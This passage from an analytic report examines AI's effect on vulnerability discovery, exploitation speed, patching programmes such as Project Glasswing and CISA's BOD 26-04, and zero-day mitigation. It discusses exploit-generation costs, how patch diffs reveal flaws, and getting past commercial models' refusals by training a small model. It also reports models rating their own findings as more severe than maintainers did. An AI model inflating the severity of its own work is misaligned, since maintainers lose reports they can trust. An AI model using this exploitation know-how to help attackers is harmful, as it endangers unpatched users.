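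Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours", which is a stronger claim than its data support. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the incidents in the report end in late 2025, before the rapid growth of AI-assisted vulnerability research. Software flaws became the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, but CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attributed this more to organisations falling behind with patches than to AI.

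If models were making exploits much quicker to write, attackers should be using more new flaws within weeks of publication. Garrity (2026) tested this in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by grouping flaws by publication date. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in the 2024 and 2025 groups. Since far more flaws were published, the share exploited that early fell. Garrity cautions that evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so the 2026 count may still grow, but it would have to grow a good deal to show a jump. Up to June 2026, this is the best evidence against a general AI-driven acceleration in the use of new flaws.

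Of the changes in the table, the shorter breakout time is the most likely to be partly due to AI. Other causes are enough to explain the change in hand-off time and most of the change in dwell time. AI could become a cause of slower patching if models keep adding to the number of flaws that need fixing, but Verizon's figures for 2025 are too early to show much of that effect.

More recent evidence suggests that AI plays a larger role. In a second report, published on 3 August, CrowdStrike (2026) describes AI as embedded across attackers' operations. It also finds that groups linked to China exploited critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours of the release of a public proof of concept, a demonstration exploit. CrowdStrike's interval starts when the demonstration is released, while VulnCheck's starts when the flaw becomes public. If a flaw becomes public on day 0, a demonstration on day 20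 and an attack on day 21, CrowdStrike's interval is one day and VulnCheck's is 21. Most flaws never get as far as a demonstration. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code or details for 26% of the vulnerabilities that received 2025 identifiers, but attacks on only 1%.

The PaperCut campaign, in which agents did save the attacker days of work, came four weeks after that report. Statistics like VulnCheck's would barely reflect it because they count vulnerabilities, not victims. The 440 break-ins would add two entries to the list, the same number as a single break-in.

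## Finding and fixing flaws before anyone attacks them

PaperCut's engineers began work on their fix when attackers were already inside customers' servers. The first defensive task, finding and fixing flaws, is supposed to happen before attackers know about them. Someone searches the code, finds a flaw, confirms it, rates its severity and reports it to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a fix. Models now search very quickly and can help with every later step, but most of those steps still end with a person's decision.

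### From search to report

The established automatic method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Models add a kind of code reading that used to need an expert, following data from file to file and looking for places where the code trusts something it should not. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities during two weeks of work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start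 of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

A search for flaws produces a list of candidates, and someone has to confirm that each one is real. A model can often do much of this too, by building an input that triggers the flaw. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, says in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) that a report with a working exploit is nearly the whole job, because an engineer can verify it at once.

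A crash shows only that the program misbehaves. Suppose a function crashes when it receives a negative length, and the model's test calls that function directly. If the finished program always checks the length before calling the function, no attacker can cause the crash, so the maintainers have a bug but not a vulnerability. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes someone who knows which inputs the maintainers expect strangers to control. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce and assess its models' findings. By October 2026, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

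Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, but models rate their own findings high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nine in ten reports are marked urgent, the ratings no longer help maintainers prioritise.

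The finder then reports the flaw privately. By convention the details stay secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so users have time to update. A model can write the report in seconds, but a maintainer still has to read it. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a project that funds open-source security, reports 88,601 new entries in the public CVE register by 29 October 2026, 125% more than by the same date a year earlier. Many are for open-source projects maintained by volunteers.

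### Why a fix can pass the tests and still be wrong

Models also draft fixes. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for companies, gives each finding a confidence level, a severity, steps to reproduce it and instructions for a patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. A bad patch can pass the usual automatic checks, which are that the patched program builds, that the input that triggered the flaw no longer triggers it, and that the project's own tests pass.

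A program that opens pictures might multiply width by height to work out how much memory a picture needs, at one byte per pixel, and store the result in a variable that cannot hold more than 4,294,967,295. A larger result wraps round and starts again from zero. A picture 100,000 pixels wide and 50,000 tall needs 5 billion bytes, but the program reserves only about 705 million. It then writes the rest of the picture over neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

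The model's proposed patch rejects any picture wider than 65,535 pixels. The program builds, it rejects the dangerous picture, and the project's tests, which use ordinary photographs, all pass. But the attacker can turn the picture on its side, making it 50,000 pixels wide and 100,000 tall. It then gets past the new check and still needs 5 billion bytes. The patch also rejects a harmless panorama 70,000 pixels wide and 1,000 tall that the old version could open. A correct fix would check the product of width and height. None of the three automatic checks would find these problems, though a reviewer who understands the code would probably see them in a minute.

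A correct fix helps nobody until it is in a version that people can install. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses what Nisimi, a security researcher, calls backport gaps, where a project has corrected its main working copy of the code but a version it has released still lacks the fix. Such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find. Anyone can read an open-source project's working copy, so attackers can look for these gaps too.

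### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest controlled test of these steps was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a system that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software on its own. Teams could not intervene after deploying their systems (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

Seven of 42 teams reached the final. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, dates the scored round to 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results in August at the DEF CON security conference. The most detailed account is *SoK* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who had the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The scored part contained 63 planted flaws in software written in C and Java. The organisers wrote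 most of them by hand so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which reuses the Java flaws as a patch-writing benchmark, notes that they often span several files and are hard to fix with simple edits.

By DARPA's count, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), so a company using only one of them should expect lower rates.

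The rules partly addressed the picture-program problem. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs of all the teams, so a patch that stopped only its own team's input could fail. Before submitting, most teams also retested their patches on a wider set of inputs, three asked a model to judge whether the patch was sound, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program. Most systems submitted accurate patches more than 75% of the time, but two did so only 31.7% and 23.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the bad submissions to bursts on a few tasks.

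The final scores are weak evidence of which system repaired code best. Atlantis won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to systems breaking down during the run. Two systems probably stalled on a single project that needed about a terabyte of disk space.

More important here, the contest had no maintainers. A patch that passed earned its points without anyone having to persuade a volunteer to accept it. Every scored project also came prepared for automatic testing, whereas someone must first do that work for ordinary software. The teams published their systems afterwards, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. They adapted the winning system to run on ordinary machines and used it to find 10 previously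 unknown bugs, three of high severity, in 8 open-source projects.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is a much larger trial, and it does involve maintainers. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It publishes a dashboard of running totals for this open-source work and a ledger listing each finding it has reported or plans to report.

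The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a message to a security mailing list that quotes the totals. The November figures are on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
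| Judged real on review | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Most reports went out without human review (1,129 of 1,596 in May and 3,225 of 5,087 in November), either because maintainers had asked for everything at once or because Anthropic chose to send them directly. The May reviews covered only findings the model had rated high or critical, so the figures for the two months aren't quite comparable.

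In the 164 days between the two dates, the totals grew by about 91 candidates, 21 reports and 3 patches a day.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within their 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the project was adding work for people who already had too much. The first reason is now much weaker. By November, all of the May reports were more than five months old, but there were only 629 patches in total. Even if every patch had gone to one of the 1,596 May reports, well under half of them would have been patched. Some of those reports were probably duplicates, which would make the share slightly higher.

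### The argument over 217 fixes

Garrity, who has tracked Glasswing for VulnCheck since April, gave the harshest assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The November ledger listed 217 findings as "fixed", up from 202 in early September. Anthropic had added 11,813 candidates over the same two months. Another 419 ledger entries had been withdrawn. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published CVE entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and calls the 217 fixes "a staggering failure". In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had objected that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found "something fishy about the data".

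The strongest reply is that 217 is the wrong number. Cornelißen (2026) checks VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's in the German article *Glasswing* and points out that the dashboard lists 629 patched findings, of which the 217 are only those marked as fixed in the ledger. The difference matters most for the claim of 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity looked in September, so its count rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. Anthropic has updated the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody outside the company can reconcile the two. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic for comment for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and had no answer by publication.

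Dividing fixes by all 37,966 candidates is also misleading, because most of them have never reached anyone who could fix them. Maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 findings that did, up from 6% in May but still low.

VulnCheck's figures on duplicates also don't support its conclusion that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic sits on them. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,654 in November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity's count of 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for VulnCheck's point.

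VulnCheck's argument about the 94.2% figure is stronger. The figure measures how often reviewers agreed that a finding was a real bug, and it includes bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainers will never fix. It covers only the 17% of candidates that people have reviewed. It is therefore a fair measure of how well the model avoids reporting bugs that don't exist, but a poor guide to how many reports are worth a maintainer's time.

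The last reply is that the ledger covers only open source, so it omits whatever Glasswing's partners repair in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to Anthropic. The 2,100 figure is often set beside the 97, but it comes from a different product that ran on a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7. Shostack + Friends' *Vulnerability Finding*, from the blog of a consultancy that specialises in threat modelling, objects that the figure has no denominator. Anthropic does not say how many flaws the companies found, or whether they already knew of some of them. The figure shows that companies can fix a lot in three weeks with a model's help, but not what share of their flaws they fixed.

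### What holds up the fixes

Much of the difference between 2,100 fixes in three weeks and 97 in six comes from who owns the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can tell an employee to fix it that day. PaperCut, which was under attack and controlled its own code, needed 16 and a half hours to fix a flaw. Whoever finds a flaw in someone else's project has to send a report and wait. Whether the code is open source matters less. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it.

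Where volunteers maintain the code, the speed of patching depends on how much time they have. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work in August 2026. The credits help only in part because they pay for time on a model, which is already in good supply.

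A maintainer can still receive mostly useless reports when the rate of real findings is high, as happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five findings that Mythos Preview had marked as confirmed, and found that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. By November Anthropic had sent 45 reports, of which Stenberg had published 34. He had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess. About a quarter of the 25 he had assessed were therefore vulnerabilities.

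Anthropic had professional testers check 97 high and critical findings from an early version of its new scanner, OSS Scanner. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. This is very different from Stenberg's result, but the testers covered 48 projects and he covers only curl, which may be unusual. The testers also judged whether each flaw was real by Anthropic's criteria, while a maintainer judges whether it matters in the program. Arapov's praise for Anthropic's reports suggests that maintainers' judgements vary a good deal between projects.

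Duplicates take up time too. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them, and in November the dashboard showed 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reports that turned out to duplicate one another, along with some it had withdrawn. If that accounts for the whole drop, about a third of the unchecked reports were not worth sending, and maintainers may have read all of them before anyone noticed.

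OSS Scanner, launched in October, does not reduce this work. Projects that sign up get the model's reports without any human review, which removes the delay at the security firms but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, which rules out those that most need help. For the others, a finder can do more of the work before reporting. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that had reported 120 findings in 15 projects, each one checked first and sent with proof, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. The project is Cornelißen's own and far smaller than Glasswing, but its fix rate is more than six times as high. However, checking everything first limits how many flaws anyone can report.

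Better patches from the model would help in the same way, as would tests that catch the sideways picture. Maintainers will accept more patches if they can trust each one after five minutes than if they have to rebuild its reasoning. The contest's systems did write patches that worked, so Shostack + Friends goes too far in arguing that if models were fit to develop software, they would already be doing so. The fact that a volunteer hasn't accepted a patch is no evidence that it is bad.

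### Does finding flaws first favour defenders?

Searching early matters because attackers have capable models too. Someone will find any flaw that a model can find, and it is better if the finder wants it fixed. There is some evidence that separate searchers find the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had already found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic reported. The 18 findings patched before Anthropic's report also suggest this overlap. If two defenders can find the same flaw within months of each other, an attacker can find it too.

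At the start of November, maintainers had received 4,458 findings that were still unpatched, and more than 30,000 candidates were waiting for review. Nobody knows how many are real and serious, but an attacker's model might also find any that are real. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if the fix is released and reaches the machines that need it before an attacker finds the flaw too.

Garrity's report on the first half of 2026 has the best available count of actual attacks. It combines Garrity's own tracking of Anthropic's findings with a list kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. Garrity concludes that AI discovery does not produce especially dangerous flaws and that, for now, access to the best models is more likely to help defenders than attackers.

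The 1.4% is only a loose comparison for the AI-found flaws. It is the number of vulnerabilities of any age first seen in attacks during the half-year, divided by the number published in the same period. It therefore includes attacks on flaws that are years old, while the AI-found flaws are mostly recent and have had little time to be attacked. A closer match would be the flaws published in the first half of 2026. Attackers used about 200 of roughly 35,000 within 31 days, or about 0.6%, which makes the AI-found flaws look twice as likely to be attacked. The most likely explanation is harmless. Researchers point their models at important software, which attackers also prefer. With only 14 cases, either comparison could change a lot. By November VulnCheck had found attacks on 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. A rate of 1.4% would have given about six, but many of the 442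 were only weeks or months old.

More seriously, the count leaves out both things the argument is about. It contains only flaws whose finders came forward, so a flaw that a criminal found with a model and kept secret will not appear as AI-found even after the attack comes to light. It also cannot include attacks that a timely fix prevented. And the summary figure does not separate attacks that came before the fix, which would mean that attackers found the flaw first, from those that came after it, which would mean that users were slow to install the fix.

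A better test would be whether zero-days become rarer. Their share of attacked vulnerabilities fell in the first half of 2026, but Glasswing is very unlikely to have caused this, because it had led to only 97 open-source patches by late May. If early discovery works as its supporters hope, the effect should appear in figures from the second half of 2026 onward, first in software whose makers fix their own code.

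## Installing fixes before attackers use the flaw

A fix protects only the machines that have it. Attackers can study it from the day it is released, so every organisation that has not yet installed it is in a race with them.

### How a fix leads attackers to the flaw

A maker usually delivers a fix as a new version of the program, and comparing it with the old version shows what changed. In the picture program described earlier, a correct fix adds a check on width times height. Anyone who notices the new check can infer that the old version mishandled very large pictures. The comparison takes more skill when the source code is secret, but it is still possible. The PaperCut attacker downloaded both versions as one of the first steps.

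A software maker could hide the fix in a routine update without mentioning security. This works less well now that a model can read every change in every release, and customers who see no warning have no reason to install the update quickly.

Skilled people used to take about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, according to 2017 research cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten this sharply for published flaws.

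*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes an April 2024 experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 published flaws (87%) when it had their public descriptions, and only 1 (7%) when it did not. In this test, nearly all the agent's success therefore depended on someone having published the flaw. Larger and harder tests gave lower rates, up to 13% on the benchmark CVE-Bench and about 20% on the 1,507 flaws in CyberGym. Those figures are now out of date, since Anthropic puts the best CyberGym scores of 2026 above 85%.

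*FORGE* (2026) gives a better idea of the cost, which averaged $1.50 per flaw. Its system tried to build a small application containing each of 603 published flaws, then attack the ones it built. It built 424 applications and triggered the flaw in 409 of them. In most cases it went on to exploit the flaw, but it took full control of only 33 applications.

Most failures came while building the application, a step a real attacker can skip because the victim has already installed the software. But a purpose-built application has none of the surrounding defences of a real network, so the 409 successes do not show how many attacks would work against one.

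Exploits for well-defended programs cost much more. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) cites Anthropic's work with Mozilla, in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs and got two working exploits for Firefox. That is still much cheaper than weeks of an expert's time. The paper also notes that commercial models often refuse such requests, which lowers the success rate. However, it describes training a small model for the task, so refusals will not stop an attacker who can do the same.

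Defenders should therefore expect exploits for ordinary software within days, and sometimes hours, of a fix's release. Attackers have not used the ability to build exploits this quickly as widely as they could. As late as June 2026, VulnCheck's counts showed no jump in the number of new flaws attacked within a month.

### From announcement to installed fix

Defenders have seven steps to complete before attackers use the flaw. The division in the table is inferred from what each step involves, not measured.

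| Step | What a model can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the fix | Reading every announcement and matching it to the software in use | Fixes that the maker doesn't announce |
| Find affected systems | Comparing inventories, scans and purchase records | Machines that nobody recorded |
| Rank | Looking up the facts about each flaw | Deciding how much a machine matters |
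| Test | Writing tests, running them and explaining failures | Building a realistic copy of the system |
| Schedule | Drafting the request for approval | Approval, and the next maintenance window |
| Install | Updating many machines at once | Restarts, suppliers and old equipment |
| Verify | Scanning again and checking versions | Machines that are switched off or out of reach |

Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, failed to find all its vulnerable systems and verify that they were patched. Murphy and Stone report that the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a flaw on 6 March 2017. Equifax's staff began patching immediately and finished within days, but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice until 30 July. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

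A model with access to Equifax's network could probably have found the forgotten application, since searching for old copies of Struts is routine work. But managers would have had to give it that access, and they had not acted on an internal audit that had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools years earlier.

Scheduling is harder to speed up. A maintenance window is an agreed time when a system may go down, and many large organisations also have a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes beforehand. Suppose the wholesaler can shut down its gateway only on Saturday nights, and the fix came out on a Saturday, day 0. Finding, ranking and testing took eight days, so the staff missed the window on day 7 and installed the fix on day 14.

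If a model had cut those eight days to six, the staff would have caught the first window and finished a few hours before the attacker arrived on the morning of day 8. Cutting the six days to one would have gained nothing more, because the staff would still have had to wait for that window unless somebody agreed to shut down the gateway midweek.

Some delays are outside the organisation's control. If a supplier runs the system, the supplier decides when to update it. A hospital may have a scanner whose manufacturer must approve every change, or a machine so old that nobody makes fixes for it. For such equipment, the practical choice is to replace it or separate it from the rest of the network.

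Many organisations have no policy of installing fixes quickly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The 2017 WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers, beginning about two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. The victims already had the fix and the time to install it, though a model could have reminded them to do so.

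### Which fixes to install first

Attackers never use about 99% of published flaws, so Mayoral-Vilches's claim that prompt patching is "an unwinnable race" now that agents write exploits is too broad. The claim also suits his company, which builds security agents. It is still difficult to know in advance which 1% of flaws matter.

The traditional guide to which flaws to fix first is the severity score, which rates from 0 to 10 how bad an attack would be. It is a poor guide to whether an attack will happen, and three other questions are better guides to that.

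- Has anyone used the flaw in a real attack? If so, an exploit exists and somebody is willing to use it.
- Can an attacker reach the system from the internet? If not, the attacker has to get in some other way first.
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack? An exploit that needs no help from the victim can hit thousands of systems in a day, while one that depends on someone opening a file spreads more slowly.

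The wholesaler has three fixes waiting. The first is for its internet-facing gateway, which has a flaw that attackers are using automatically. The second is for a document viewer with a flaw that attackers are also using, but they need an employee to open a file. The third is for an accounting program that only the office network can reach, where nobody has reported an attack. The accounting flaw has the highest severity score, 9.8, so it would come first under the old method, but it comes last under the three questions.

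Evidence that attackers are using a flaw appears only after they have attacked someone, and CISA's list of exploited flaws omits many that VulnCheck has seen attackers use. Mayoral-Vilches reports that severity scores and the usual forecasts of exploitation have become worse at predicting which flaws attackers will use soon.

Whether attackers can automate an exploit may soon no longer help decide which flaws to fix first. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, now tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. This is prudent, given what models can do. But if the answer is almost always yes, the order of fixes depends on the other two questions.

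### The three-day deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a Binding Operational Directive dated 10 June, requires US federal civilian agencies to use this kind of ranking. Companies don't have to follow it, though CISA encourages them to. It replaces a 2021 directive that gave agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws, whatever system they were on.

The directive adds a fourth question to the three above, whether a successful attacker gains total or only partial control of the system. For each flaw, CISA publishes whether attacks are known, whether they can be automated and how much control they give. Each agency must determine which of its own systems are publicly exposed.

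The four answers can combine in sixteen ways, each with a deadline. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarises them as follows.

| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for break-ins | On CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not on the list, but exposed, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws, and some serious unlisted ones |
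| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw with partial control on an internal system |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

The first row applies to more cases than early coverage suggested. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* used a flaw that meets all four criteria as its example of a three-day case. According to Tenable, a listed flaw that gives total control has the three-day deadline even on an internal system. If so, taking such a system off the internet would not give the agency more time, although it does for many other flaws.

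The extra check looks for intruders who got in before the fix. *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, sets out the timetable in CISA's guidance. Within two hours of a flaw's listing, the agency should work out whether it falls in this category. Within the first 24 hours, it should save evidence that would vanish when a machine restarts, and then install the critical fix. A report on what happened is due by hour 72. Installing the fix first would be faster, but would destroy some of the evidence.

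CISA (2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI may shorten the time between a fix and an attack, and letting less urgent work wait frees up effort. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell in the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 50,000 open cases would have 500 urgent ones and could put off 30,000.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list and is now at runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Carpenter (2026) notes in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that these are calendar days, so a deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday. Carpenter also expects change advisory boards to make the deadlines harder to meet, and found few commercial scanners that could rank flaws in this way. Nobody can yet say who is right, because agencies don't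 have to meet the new deadlines until 7 December 2026.

Where the three-day deadline depends on a CISA listing, it comes too late to help the first organisations attacked, because CISA needs evidence of an attack before the three days can start.

### How many systems are still exposed

A simple calculation shows how much faster installation could help. Suppose that installation times follow an exponential distribution, which means that every day the same fraction of the remaining unpatched systems gets the fix. If the median time is m days, the share still exposed after t days is

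share exposed = 2^(−t/m)

With Verizon's median of 43 days, the share still unpatched on day 5 is 2^(−5/43), or about 92%. With a median of 3 days, it is 2^(−5/3), or about 31%.

| Time since the fix | Median 43 days | Median 14 days | Median 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 99.7% | 99% | 96% |
| 1 day | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| 5 days | 92% | 78% | 31% |
| 14 days | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| 30 days | 62% | 23% | 0.1% |

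This is a simplification because real organisations patch many machines in the first week and leave some unpatched for years, so the true curve falls faster at first and then flattens out. The 43-day median also leaves out flaws that organisations never fully fixed. The table is useful for comparing speeds, but it doesn't predict how many systems will be vulnerable on a given day.

A three-day median is also much less demanding than a three-day deadline. Under the same assumption, an agency that wanted 99% of its systems fixed by day 3 would need a median of about 11 hours, so Beardsley's doubts look reasonable.

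The benefit of faster patching depends on when the attack comes. If it comes on day 14, cutting the median patching time from 43 days to 3 lowers the share of systems still exposed from 80% to 4%. If the attacker needs just four hours, the same cut lowers it only from 99.7% to 96%.

### The cost of haste

Installing an update can itself cause an outage. In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had outages or other technical failures. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the failures were connected or that anyone had attacked.

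The NSA's outage has the clearest link to patching. An internal system that its staff use to share classified information went down on Tuesday 17 November, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to the patching of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites other sources who gave the same explanation. The system appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

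The evidence that rushed fixes caused the outages is weaker. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that fixes for AI-found flaws caused the recent outages. A congressional official described the number of patches as "more than the system was designed for". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on the same report, so the two articles don't confirm each other. The explanation also doesn't fit every case, since Nextgov, where DiMolfetta writes, traced the FAA's failure to old technology.

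CISA's three-day deadline cannot have caused the NSA's outage, because it was not yet in force and the directive excludes national security systems. But if agencies patch faster from December, some will have similar failures. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) reports that Clayton has told the public to expect "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service".

Whether to skip the tests depends on the flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing an update takes ten days and would catch any fault. An untested update has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking the order system, which would cost €50,000, so skipping the tests costs €2,500 on average. A break-in would cost €2 million.

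If the chance of an attack through the flaw is 0.1% a day, waiting ten days carries a risk of about 1% and costs €20,000 on average, so the company should install the fix at once. If the chance is 0.001% a day, waiting costs €200 on average and the company should test first. Installing at once and testing first cost the same when the daily risk is 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the risk is often higher than that for a flaw that attackers are already using against internet-facing systems, and probably far lower for one in an internal program that nobody has attacked.

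A company can update a few machines first, watch them for several hours, and then update the rest, keeping the old version ready in case something breaks. A model can help by watching the first machines for errors and stopping the roll-out if it finds any. Updating in stages doesn't work for the wholesaler's gateway, because there is only one.

### When there is no fix yet

Installing fixes faster does not help against a zero-day, because the maker has not yet released one. Until it does, a defender can only make the flaw harder to reach.

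**Blocking rules** in a web application firewall or a similar filter are the quickest option. Staff can add a rule within minutes, usually without restarting the system behind the filter, and a model can draft one as soon as someone has captured an example of the attack. But a rule that is too narrow can miss variants of the attack, and one that is too broad blocks legitimate users. A filter also helps only if it sits in front of the flaw, and attackers usually reach the wholesaler's gateway before anything else.

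**Reducing exposure** doesn't require anyone to understand the flaw. The wholesaler could switch off remote access, or accept connections only from known addresses. PaperCut's advice to take servers off the internet is one example. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that removing a system from public exposure can move 76.7% of its flaws to longer deadlines under the directive. Similarly, FedRAMP doesn't require a cloud provider to fix a flaw fully if the provider has made sure that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet.

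A company can limit disruption to its users by deciding in advance which services it can do without for a few days, so nobody has to argue about it during an attack.

**Early warning** can come from surges in scanning. Attackers who plan to use a flaw widely need to know which machines run the software, so they may send requests to large parts of the internet. Sensors like GreyNoise's receive these requests and can show a sudden rise in scanning for one product before anyone has published a flaw in it. A model can sort the requests and work out which product the senders are looking for.

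A surge in scanning is an ambiguous signal, because security researchers also scan the internet and attackers also search for old flaws. Suppose scans for the wholesaler's type of gateway surge six times a year and a zero-day follows once. Shutting off remote access each time would mean five unnecessary interruptions. Restricting logins to known addresses for a week each time might be worth it, since most staff would hardly notice. A surge justifies measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Defenders also get no such warning of an attacker who already has a list of targets or wants to break into only one company.

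Once somebody catches a zero-day, others can act only if they hear about it. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws that attackers are using, with a first notice due within 24 hours, as Mayoral-Vilches explains. Those reports go to the authorities, so the wholesaler benefits only if the maker or the authorities also tell customers what to switch off.

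## Noticing an intrusion and sorting real alerts from false ones

When an attacker exploits a zero-day or an unpatched flaw, the defender's next chance to stop them is to notice the intrusion. Detection software can do this within seconds, but it also raises alerts about a lot of harmless activity, so somebody has to sort the real alerts from the false ones.

### Where alerts come from, and why most are false

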